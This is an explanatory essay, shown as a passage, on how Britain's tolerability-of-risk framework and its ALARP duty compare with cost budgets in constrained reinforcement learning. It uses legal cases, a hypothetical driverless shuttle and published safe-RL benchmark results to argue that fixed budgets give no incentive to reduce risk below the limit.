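# Tolerability-of-risk and ALARP criteria as templates for safety budgets in learned systems

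## What do the tolerability-of-risk framework and a cost budget each require?

British safety regulators use the tolerability-of-risk framework to judge how much danger a work activity may impose on employees and the public. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, published the framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it in 2001 to all the hazards it regulates. The framework sets a ceiling on risk and treats very small risks as broadly acceptable. Whoever runs the activity must also keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

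Cost budgets are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Training favours high-reward behaviour even when it is harmful, so designers who care about safety measure harm separately, as "cost", and set an upper limit on it. Training then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping expected cost within that limit.

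An engineer setting that limit for a driverless vehicle will want a defensible number, and HSE's ceiling is an obvious place to look. HSE also imposes a duty to reduce risk further, which still applies once the risk is below the ceiling. A cost budget does not obviously impose any such duty, because a system solves the problem its designers set whether its cost is just under the limit or far below it.

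### From a nuclear inquiry to a general framework

The framework grew out of a planning dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, to give experts, Parliament and the public something definite to discuss. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Michael Barnes QC examined the document closely in his inquiry into a planned station at Hinkley Point, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992. In the revision, HSE recalled that the exercise had been new, that many experts had thought the numbers too difficult for the public, and that some had openly maintained that most people only wished to believe there was no risk.

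HSE used "tolerable" to describe a risk that people live with for the sake of some benefit, while the operator keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. This differs from an accepted risk, which is taken more or less as it is.

HSE's 1992 text describes a regime with two requirements for radiation, asbestos, lead and some other hazards. The regulator sets a level of personal exposure that nobody may exceed, and each employer must then reduce exposure below that level as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE added that the law requires employers "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable."

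HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), known to practitioners as R2P2, extended the scheme from nuclear plants to all risks under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and kept its two steps. For example, the chemical regulations of the time set maximum exposure limits for certain dangerous substances. Keeping the air in a workshop just under the limit was not enough to comply, because employers also had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

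### The three regions and the criteria behind them

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk rises from bottom to top. "Risk" here covers both individual risk, meaning the yearly probability that an activity kills a specified person, and the wider concern that the activity arouses in society, for example because one accident could kill many people at once.

The top of the triangle is the unacceptable region. HSE rules out activities there, whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. The exception matters for some storage sites overseen by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), because their large hazards cannot simply be switched off. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a site may keep operating in this region only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable option would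 reduce the risk in the short term. ONR will also want a clear plan for the longer term.

The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, where the risks resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between the top and bottom regions. People accept risks in this region in return for jobs, electricity, cheaper goods or convenience. HSE requires that someone assess these risks properly on the best available evidence, keep the remaining risk ALARP, and review it periodically, since a new technique may have made a further reduction practicable. By the same reasoning, HSE explained in 1992 that as technology improved, it could set a stricter "benchmark" for new plants while leaving the ceiling for all plants unchanged.

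HSE's framework has three regions instead of one rule because it drew on research into how regulators decide, which had found three basic criteria. An equity criterion holds that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, and it usually leads to a limit that applies to everyone. A utility criterion compares what a safety measure costs with the harm it prevents, and regulators can weight the comparison towards safety, as British practice does with a test of "gross disproportion". A technology criterion requires only that the operator use state-of-the-art controls.

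The equity, utility and technology criteria each have problems when used alone. Equity limits tend to rest on worst-case scenarios, which overstate the risk and can force spending out of proportion to the gain. The utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk, so large enough benefits can justify any level of danger to any person. It also leaves out the objections of people who find a hazard morally unacceptable. The technology criterion ignores cost. HSE remarked that, if applied literally, it would require makers of wooden furniture to keep their factories as clean as a plant that produces medicines.

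Of the framework's three criteria, equity governs the top of the triangle, utility predominates in the middle and at the bottom, and technology supplements both throughout, mostly as established good practice. HSE expects good-practice controls "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs, even if a calculation shows that a few minutes without it would add almost nothing to the yearly risk.

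### The fatality figures

HSE set numerical boundaries only for risks of death. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE set this limit at roughly the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced higher risks.

For a member of the public, the limit is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE thought it should be lower by at least that factor because people living near a plant are not paid by it. HSE noted that this limit happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, at a time when traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain. For both workers and the public, a risk is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year, which HSE likened to the risk of electrocution at home.

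Barnes had wanted stricter figures, proposing a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public near the new Hinkley Point station. HSE adopted that as the benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum tolerable risk to any individual from a large plant in any industry. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make that a standard of tolerability because the average depends on who is counted. Including contract staff who never go near the radiation lowers the average without making anyone safer. The same objection applies to any limit on an average.

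### How firmly HSE holds to its own numbers

In 2001 HSE described its tolerability figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, not rigid benchmarks for all circumstances. It also conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason is that HSE derived the ceiling, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, from the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries fall well below it. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services.

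The other reason is that public concern usually determines what regulators require before the level of individual risk becomes decisive. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, a rate below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants had little say in the risk and were often young. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historical death rate was low.

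Copying the ceiling into a cost budget is a problem because HSE expects hardly anyone to come near that level of risk. For safety, HSE relies on the duty to reduce risk below the ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE has changed its position on how small a risk that duty covers. In 1992 it wrote that risks in the lowest region "need not claim attention", and that the regulator need not ask employers for further improvement as long as it was satisfied that the low levels would hold in practice. Read literally, this means employers could stop reducing a risk once it fell to 1 in a million. The 2001 version is stricter because, although the regulator would still not usually press for more in the broadly acceptable region, HSE now stated that duty-holders, the organisations and people with the legal duty, must reduce risk wherever reasonably practicable.

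ONR has since distinguished more clearly between the legal duty, which applies in all three regions, and the categories "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable", which are the regulator's policy. No law requires a risk to fall into either category as such. Inspectors use the categories to decide where to spend their time. When ONR leaves a very small risk alone, it does so to save staff time, and it says this decision "is not a green light for dutyholders to forego ALARP considerations".

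Ministers are now reconsidering this point for the nuclear industry. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that government, instead of individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In its response of March 2026, the UK government left HSE's framework and its numerical boundaries unchanged, but announced an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies them, to report by June 2026. The panel's questions included whether ONR should presume that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level are ALARP unless there are compelling reasons to the contrary. That presumption would make the lower boundary much more like a budget, because an operator that met it would normally not have to reduce its risks further. ONR is also revising its own safety principles. It consulted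 on them from 27 July to 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

HSE describes the 2001 document as a guide to its own decisions and warns against using it as a guide to making a risk assessment, on the web pages that host it (*Expert guidance on risk management*). HSE knew that companies would imitate the approach anyway and said they were welcome to, provided they allowed for the difference between a regulator's position and their own.

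### What a cost budget is

A hypothetical shuttle service with a fleet of small driverless buses in one town can illustrate the terms of reinforcement learning.

A shuttle's **state** at each moment includes its position and speed, the colour of the traffic light, and any cyclist on its left. The shuttle then takes an **action**, such as braking, steering or holding its speed. The **policy**, written π, is the rule that selects an action in each state or gives each possible action a probability. In current systems it is usually a trained neural network. An **episode** is one complete run, which here means one trip.

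Each step has a **reward** r, which scores what the designers want, such as progress along the route and punctual arrival, and a **cost** c, which scores what they want to avoid. For the hypothetical shuttle service, c is the number of people killed at that step, which is almost always zero. Counting deaths keeps the comparison with HSE's figures simple, but real projects seldom train on deaths directly because they are far too rare to learn from. They use stand-ins such as collisions or near misses.

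If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of a trip and a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions, the policy's performance comes down to two expected totals:

J_r(π) = E_π[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

J_c(π) = E_π[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ]

E_π is the average over all possible trips under policy π, each weighted by its probability, and T is the last step of the trip. J_r(π) is therefore the average reward per trip, and J_c(π) is the average number of deaths per trip, which is a tiny fraction of one.

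The standard way to put a safety limit into this picture is the **constrained Markov decision process**. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further influence from how the shuttle got there. The problem to solve is:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The number d is the **cost budget**, and it limits an average over trips.

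The inequality rules out every policy with an expected cost above d, however well it performs. In this respect d is stricter than HSE's ceiling, which can be exceeded for exceptional reasons. Among the remaining policies, only reward matters. If two of them earn the same reward but one kills half as many people as the other, they are equally good solutions. If the more dangerous one runs slightly faster and so earns slightly more reward, it is the better solution.

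### The hypothetical shuttle service in numbers

Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service exposes 100,000 residents to risk, as passengers, pedestrians or other road users. The fleet makes 10 million trips a year, and the operator expects one death a year under the present policy π. If the risk is spread evenly, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. The expected number of deaths per trip is 1 in 10 million, so J_c(π) = 0.0000001.

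HSE's two boundaries for the public convert into the same units:

| | Yearly risk of death per resident | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hypothetical shuttle service, present policy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Boundary of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |

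The hypothetical shuttle service falls in the tolerable region, since its risk of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the ceiling and ten times the broadly acceptable boundary. This placement is approximate because HSE set its public ceiling with large industrial plants in mind, and because its limits protect the individual who bears the risk, whereas 1 in 100,000 is an average over a whole town. Someone who crosses the shuttle route on foot four times a day bears more than the average risk.

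HSE's framework requires the operator to show that the risk is below the ceiling, which it is, and that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure. It would have to adopt a measure such as lower speeds outside schools or a second sensor on each vehicle unless it could show that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the gain. The following year, the operator would have to reassess whether any further measures were reasonably practicable.

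A cost budget sets one requirement, which depends entirely on where the designer puts d. If d is at the ceiling, 1 in 1 million per trip, the present policy passes and uses only a tenth of the budget. A faster policy that killed nine people a year would also pass, and would replace the present one if it earned more reward. If d is instead at the broadly acceptable boundary, 1 in 100 million, the present policy fails, although HSE would tolerate it provided the operator had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

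## When does British law call a risk reduction reasonably practicable?

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" but sets no numerical threshold. The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service cannot learn from the Act whether it must fit a second sensor to each vehicle or slow the fleet down. British regulators decide this with a test from a 1949 judgment about a rockfall in a coal mine. A Supreme Court judge has since doubted part of that test, and in March 2026 ministers promised to define its central term in legislation.

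### The rockfall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and it gave way at a "glassy slant", a patch of slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner's only defence was to prove that this had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which ran the colliery, argued that the wall had looked strong and given no sign of the defect. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

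The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Edwards v National Coal Board* because only some roadways needed support and the Board had not assessed which ones. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must make a "computation" before any accident happens, weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner may give to cost.

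HSE interprets "gross" as a bias on the side of safety. A duty-holder must keep spending after the cost exceeds the benefit, when a business making an ordinary investment would stop. HSE also applies the Court's answer to the Board's all-or-nothing argument, so when a control would cost too much across a whole system, the duty-holder must still check whether it is practicable in places where the risk is high or the cost is low. The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service could not refuse to slow its vehicles outside schools merely because slowing them on every street would ruin the timetable.

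### The doubt raised in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*

Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989. The noise there, at about 86 decibels, damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that this would not remove all risk. The Factories Act 1961 required her employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found for Mrs Baker. Lady Justice Smith held that an employer could reject a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between its burden and the risk.

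The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011 by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called Smith's requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", meaning that she had added to what Parliament wrote. In his view, the employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

He also drew on *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a House of Lords case about a miner killed by a roof fall, which was caused by an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the judges did not require this because the danger was very rare, the expense was considerable, and props would have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security. Lord Keith, one of the judges, doubted that an employer's liability could depend solely on the proportion between risk and sacrifice.

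Lord Mance's remark has limited legal weight because the majority had already found the factory "safe" by the standards of its day, so the UK Supreme Court did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before the remark and cited *Edwards* with approval. Lord Saville briefly agreed with both. The two dissenting judges kept gross disproportion as the test. *Edwards* therefore remains the leading authority, although a future court that wanted a more even balance between cost and safety could start from Lord Mance's remark.

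The judges also disagreed about whether an employer can rely on an official limit, which matters more for a safety budget. The majority held that an average employer could treat the 90-decibel limit as an acceptable standard until the late 1980s. Lord Kerr, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had told employers that lower levels were safe. The code's foreword called the code "a blueprint for action", but he thought employers had used it as a blueprint for inaction. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the ruling effectively ended claims over noise between 85 and 90 decibels for the years 1978 to 1989.

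Two larger companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly, could not rely on the limit for as long. By 1983 they understood the risk below 90 decibels better than other employers, and the Court held them potentially liable from 1985. The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service would probably be in the same position, because a driverless fleet records its near misses and the operator soon knows more about the danger than the people who write general standards.

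### Good practice first

In most cases, HSE's inspectors compare what the duty-holder does with relevant good practice rather than starting with Asquith's computation. Relevant good practice means the controls that HSE already accepts as reducing a given risk ALARP, which inspectors find in approved codes of practice, HSE guidance and recognised standards. Whoever established the practice has already considered its cost and the remaining risk, so a duty-holder that follows it can usually skip the calculation, although the legal duty still applies.

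HSE warns that a practice may fall short of ALARP even if the whole industry follows it. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous installations, treats good practice as the minimum standard. For some hazards, good practice does not exist or does not go far enough. For example, most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

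The duty-holder then has to look for further measures itself. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, set two questions for operators of major chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first with a list of possible measures, which HSE thought would rarely be empty. For each measure, the operator either adopts it or shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

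HSE has rules about what the operator may count as a cost:

- Installation, operation and maintenance count, as do productivity losses that result directly from the measure. If a new guard slows a machine down, the lost output is part of the sacrifice.
- The cost of a temporary shutdown counts, but HSE expects the operator to keep it low, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance.
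- Savings to the operator reduce the cost.
- The operator's ability to pay is irrelevant. A struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one.

When calculating the benefit of a safety measure, an operator must subtract any risk the measure adds for other people. For example, a fan that protects workers by clearing fumes from a workshop may blow those fumes at people outside.

If several measures pass the test, HSE expects the duty-holder to choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, as long as the cost is not grossly disproportionate. It will not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Adding a device to an existing plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, so the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service might justifiably leave a sensor off its present vehicles and still have to include it in the next model.

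### How much disproportion is gross?

To compare money with deaths, an analyst needs a **value of preventing a fatality**. Official appraisals use this figure to value many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not to price the life of a known person. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly risk of death for each of the 100,000 residents in the hypothetical shuttle town by 1 in 100,000. It would prevent one expected death a year. If the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million, the measure is worth £2 million a year, or £20 per resident.

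HSE valued preventing a fatality at about £1 million in 2001, and its COMAH guidance gave about £1.65 million for 2008. Doubling this value halves the ratio of cost to benefit for every measure.

Let C be the yearly cost of a measure, ΔN the number of expected deaths it prevents each year, and V the value of preventing a fatality. The operator must adopt the measure if

C ≤ k × V × ΔN

The operator may refuse a risk reduction only if its cost is more than k times its benefit, where k is the **disproportion factor**. Setting k at 1 gives an ordinary break-even test. *Edwards* requires k to be greater than 1 but does not specify by how much, and HSE has never adopted a formula. HSE has said only that k should rise with the level of risk, following Tucker, and that "the disproportion must always be gross".

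HSE's guidance for hazardous installations comes closest to giving figures. The disproportion factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, close to the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the upper limit of the tolerable region. Inspectors use professional judgement between those points. The COMAH guidance also gave 10 as a suggested upper value, but described the way the factor changes with risk as "still unclear".

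That withdrawn guidance was more lenient about the lowest risks. In the broadly acceptable region, it assumed a factor of zero for an operator that followed good practice, which means the operator may refuse any measure that has a cost. The operator should still consider obvious and cheap measures. The zero factor conflicts with HSE's 2001 statement that the duty continues in all three regions.

HSE says the factor should rise with the risk because estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and a mistake leads to more deaths when the risk is high. It warns its inspectors that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Where uncertainty is large, it expects duty-holders to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face, without waiting for a conclusive calculation.

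### Three measures for the hypothetical shuttle service

The hypothetical shuttle service expects one death a year under its present policy. Suppose its engineers propose three measures, A, B and C, each of which adds to the one before. With the value of preventing a fatality at £2 million, the figures are:

| Measure | Expected deaths a year, before and after | Cost a year | Value of deaths prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
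|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 0.6 | £0.5 million | £0.8 million | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 to 0.5 | £0.5 million | £0.2 million | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 to 0.48 | £1 million | £0.04 million | 25 |

Measure A pays for itself, so any version of the test requires it. Measure B costs two and a half times what it is worth. The operator may refuse it under a break-even test but must adopt it under a disproportion factor of 3. Measure C costs 25 times what it is worth, so the operator may refuse it even under a factor of 10, the minimum that HSE uses at the ceiling.

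Measure B is therefore in dispute, and HSE's published figures do not settle whether the operator must adopt it. The present risk to each resident is ten times the broadly acceptable boundary and a tenth of the ceiling. Suppose the factor is 1 at that boundary and 10 at the ceiling. If it rises in a straight line with risk, it is about 1.8 for the hypothetical shuttle service, and the operator may refuse B. If it grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in risk, it is about 3.2, and the operator must adopt B. HSE endorses neither method, so an inspector would have to argue from the circumstances and from what other operators have done about similar hazards.

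The value of preventing a fatality matters just as much. With the £1 million that HSE used in 2001, the ratio rises to 1.25 for A and 5 for B, so A would fail a break-even test and B would fail even with a factor of 3.

An operator can also change the result by grouping measures. Together, all three cost £2 million and prevent 0.52 deaths, a benefit valued at £1.04 million. They cost 1.9 times that benefit, so a factor of 3 would appear to justify C, although C adds almost nothing. But B and C together cost about six times what they are worth, so an operator that presented them as a single upgrade could appear justified in refusing both. To avoid both errors, the analyst has to work out what each separable measure adds.

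### The dispute over the nuclear industry

In 2025, the UK government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reopened the question of how much to spend on safety and called for a reset on proportionality. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government kept the term "gross disproportion" and promised to define it in legislation. It also promised to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any change before the end of the year.

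The reformers' case rests mainly on delay and expense. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. Operators justify their precautions in documents called safety cases. The UK government complains that consultants write some of these to satisfy regulators and that the operators hardly use them. It also objects to operators applying special nuclear procedures to scaffolding and lifting equipment that have no bearing on nuclear safety.

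When HSE weighs a safety measure, it counts only the duty-holder's own sacrifice. If a safety upgrade delays a power station by a year, the developer's extra costs count, but the harm from the fossil fuel burned in the meantime does not. The UK government plans to let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth in its decisions. This would address a gap in the *Edwards* computation, but it could also let large public benefits outweigh the protection of people who live near a plant.

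Measure B illustrates the case for keeping a strong version of the test. If "gross" came to mean little more than break-even, the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service could refuse B, and the town would expect one more death every ten years. The bias towards safety also protects against optimistic analysis, because an operator usually prepares its own estimates and gains from a high figure for cost and a low one for benefit. Under a break-even test, a small error in the operator's favour is enough to justify refusing a worthwhile measure, whereas a factor of 3 or 10 means the error has to be much larger.

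Both sides can argue that their approach offers more certainty. Ministers want employers to know what the law requires, which employers now have to infer from a 1949 judgment and from guidance that gives no formula. But courts and inspectors have decades of experience with the existing words and would have to interpret a new definition from the beginning. A definition for the nuclear industry alone could also give one phrase two meanings on the same site, one for radiation and another for falls from a ladder. A single fixed factor would be clearest, but it would abandon Tucker's principle that cost should count for less as risk rises.

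The UK government says it wants to maintain the level of protection for workers and the public. Whether a definition does so will depend largely on the factor it sets. The promise of March 2026 contains no number, so nobody can judge this from it.

### When a target becomes a pass mark

Ministers also criticise how the nuclear industry uses numerical targets. ONR's guidance includes a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. The UK government calls this target too conservative, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. It says the target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

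The target is small compared with the average dose, as expected for a figure near the bottom of the tolerability scale. A common estimate is that each sievert carries about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, so a dose of 0.02 millisieverts gives a risk of about 1 in a million, which is HSE's broadly acceptable boundary. The claim that upgrades bring no health benefit is harder to defend. The UK government has chosen to keep the linear no-threshold model, the international standard for radiation protection, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. Under that model, every reduction brings some benefit, and the fair complaint is that the benefit is tiny compared with the cost.

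The gross disproportion test already allows an operator to refuse such an upgrade. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service had reduced its risk to the broadly acceptable boundary, where it would expect 0.1 deaths a year. Eliminating that risk would be worth £0.2 million a year. With a factor of 2, the operator could refuse any further measure that cost more than £0.4 million a year, even one that eliminated the risk. If nuclear operators pay far more than this for similar gains, the more likely cause is that they and their inspectors treat the target as a pass mark and don't compare cost with benefit.

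A fixed risk target can also make people less safe. An operator that has met the target may stop looking for improvements, even cheap ones, and an operator whose risk is just above it may spend heavily to meet it when the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

The UK government also asked its expert panel to consider whether the nuclear industry should derive numerical targets from HSE's framework at all. Ministers told ONR and the Environment Agency to review their own figures in light of the panel's advice, and said they would take further action if the results fell short. They want the new guidance to be "a flexible tool, not a checklist".

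## Can a fixed cost budget express a duty to keep reducing risk?

A constrained Markov decision process requires a training algorithm to keep cost within a budget but gives it no incentive to go lower, so an algorithm that stops at the budget is working as designed. A nuclear operator that treats meeting a risk target as sufficient is misapplying the law. An operator can still choose a budget that matches an ALARP decision, but the match lasts only until the technology, knowledge or prices behind that decision change.

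### The price of cost

Many safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms enforce a budget through an adjustable penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated tasks for testing such algorithms, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

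The formula behind this is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The expected reward J_r(π), the expected cost J_c(π) and the budget d are as before. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Training searches for the policy with the highest L and adjusts λ as it goes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

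Here η is a small positive step size. λ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and falls until it reaches zero when the cost is below the budget.

At the optimum, λ(J_c(π) − d) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the policy uses the whole budget or λ is zero. If the best policy is inside the budget, the Lagrangian reduces to the reward J_r(π), and no term in it favors lowering cost further.

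Where reward and cost conflict, the best policy uses the whole budget. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service has a budget of ten expected deaths a year, HSE's ceiling. Its present policy causes one expected death a year, and the fastest policy available would cause 19. The operator could toss a coin before each trip to choose between them. This would meet the budget, with ten expected deaths a year, and earn more reward than the present policy. The same method improves any policy that is under budget whenever the highest-reward policy is over budget.

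Economists call λ at the optimum a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint is loosened. For the hypothetical shuttle service, it is the reward the operator would gain from permission to cause one more expected death.

### A nearly free saving that the budget ignores

Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service can choose between two policies. The faster one has a reward of 100 and a cost of 1.0, and the slower one has a reward of 99.9 and a cost of 0.6. Cost means expected deaths a year, and each unit of reward is worth £1 million a year to the operator.

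Both policies meet a budget of 1.0, so training selects the faster one. The slower policy would prevent 0.4 deaths a year for £100,000, which is £250,000 per death prevented. That is an eighth of the £2 million value of preventing a fatality, so even a break-even test would require the slower policy. A budget of 0.6 would select it, but the designer would first have to find out that reaching 0.6 costs so little.

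The present policy already meets the budget of 1.0, so the budget also doesn't require the operator to adopt any of measures A, B and C, the safety upgrades its engineers proposed. Retraining could even cancel the benefit of an upgrade the operator adopted voluntarily. Measure A would reduce expected deaths from 1.0 to 0.6, leaving 0.4 of the budget unused. The next round of training could then find a faster policy that brought expected deaths back to 1.0.

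Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who promoted cost budgets, defended stopping at the limit in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym. They argued that safety requirements generally have a "saturation point", below which a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. This is plausible for some stand-in costs, since a robot that already passes a vase at a safe distance gains little by doubling that distance. It is much less plausible when the cost is expected deaths, where HSE wants every reduction unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

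Ray and colleagues did give some credit for extra safety when they ranked agents. Of two agents that met the limit and earned equal reward, they preferred the one with the lower cost over the whole of training. That rule only breaks ties, so it does not help a safer policy with a reward of 99.9 against one with 100. Some recent work uses a simpler convention. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether each method meets the cost limit, then compares reward among those that do.

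### Where trained agents settle

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves towards goals or pushes objects around an area full of hazards. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. Across 18 tasks, they tested two algorithms that use a multiplier, and the excess over the limit was only about 2% to 3% of the excess for an agent trained on reward alone.

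The limit of 25 is still a common default. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, used it to compare eight algorithms on a faster set of simulated tasks. On the easiest version of a task in which a robot travels between goals, they measured these averages over ten training runs:

| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed price | 27.1 | 10.2 |
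| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a feedback controller | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost exceeds the limit | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update to the policy | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| PPOSauté | Includes the remaining budget in the state | 33.9 | 94.0 |

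Six of these algorithms have a cost limit of 25, and five finished within 0.2 of it. The sixth, PPOSauté, failed to enforce the limit. The task itself does not push cost towards 25, since PPOCost, which penalises cost but has no limit, finished at 10.2.

Tomilin and colleagues also found that a better training method can raise reward without lowering cost. In a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, they reduced a setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. An operator with an ALARP duty would have to ask whether it could give up some of the extra reward for a lower cost.

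Sometimes the limit has no effect. In the easiest version of a task where a two-legged robot walks past hazards, PPO, which ignores cost, finished with a cost of 15.0, and PPOLag finished slightly higher at 16.6. In another such task, where a humanoid robot has to stay low, PPOLag's cost was 6.4 against PPO's 20.2. But PPOLag also earned only about half as much reward, so its cost may have been lower because it learned the task less well.

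Changing the limit is a more direct test of whether agents use their allowance. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, trained several algorithms on a similar navigation task with limits of 25, 15 and 5. Three of them gave these results:

| Algorithm | Limit 25: reward, cost | Limit 15: reward, cost | Limit 5: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-Lag | 23.5, 24.1 | 23.9, 15.8 | 22.7, 4.1 |
| CVPO | 26.8, 24.9 | 26.4, 17.8 | 25.8, 7.3 |
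| SAC-PID | 26.2, 26.5 | 15.0, 8.7 | 11.4, 2.9 |

With TD3-Lag, the lowest limit cut cost by 83% and reward by about 3%. This is close to the two-policy example, because the agent could have been far safer with little loss of reward but did not become so until the researchers lowered the limit. The size of the reward loss is uncertain, since each limit had only five training runs and the standard deviation of reward was about 3 points, but the fall in cost is much clearer. SAC-PID lost more than half its reward on the same task, so how much reward an agent loses by reducing cost depends partly on the training algorithm.

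### Using the allowance and missing the limit

If an agent's average cost is 25.1 under a limit of 25, the extra 0.1 is a training error that better training would remove. Better training would not bring the cost down to 5, even if 5 was achievable, because an agent that averages near 25 has found the kind of solution that the designers asked for.

According to Liu and colleagues, the error arises because the multiplier falls once a policy is inside the limit. Reward then dominates the next updates and the policy may move outside again, so cost swings around the limit during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the falling multiplier as useful, because it allows more exploration when costs are well below the limit.

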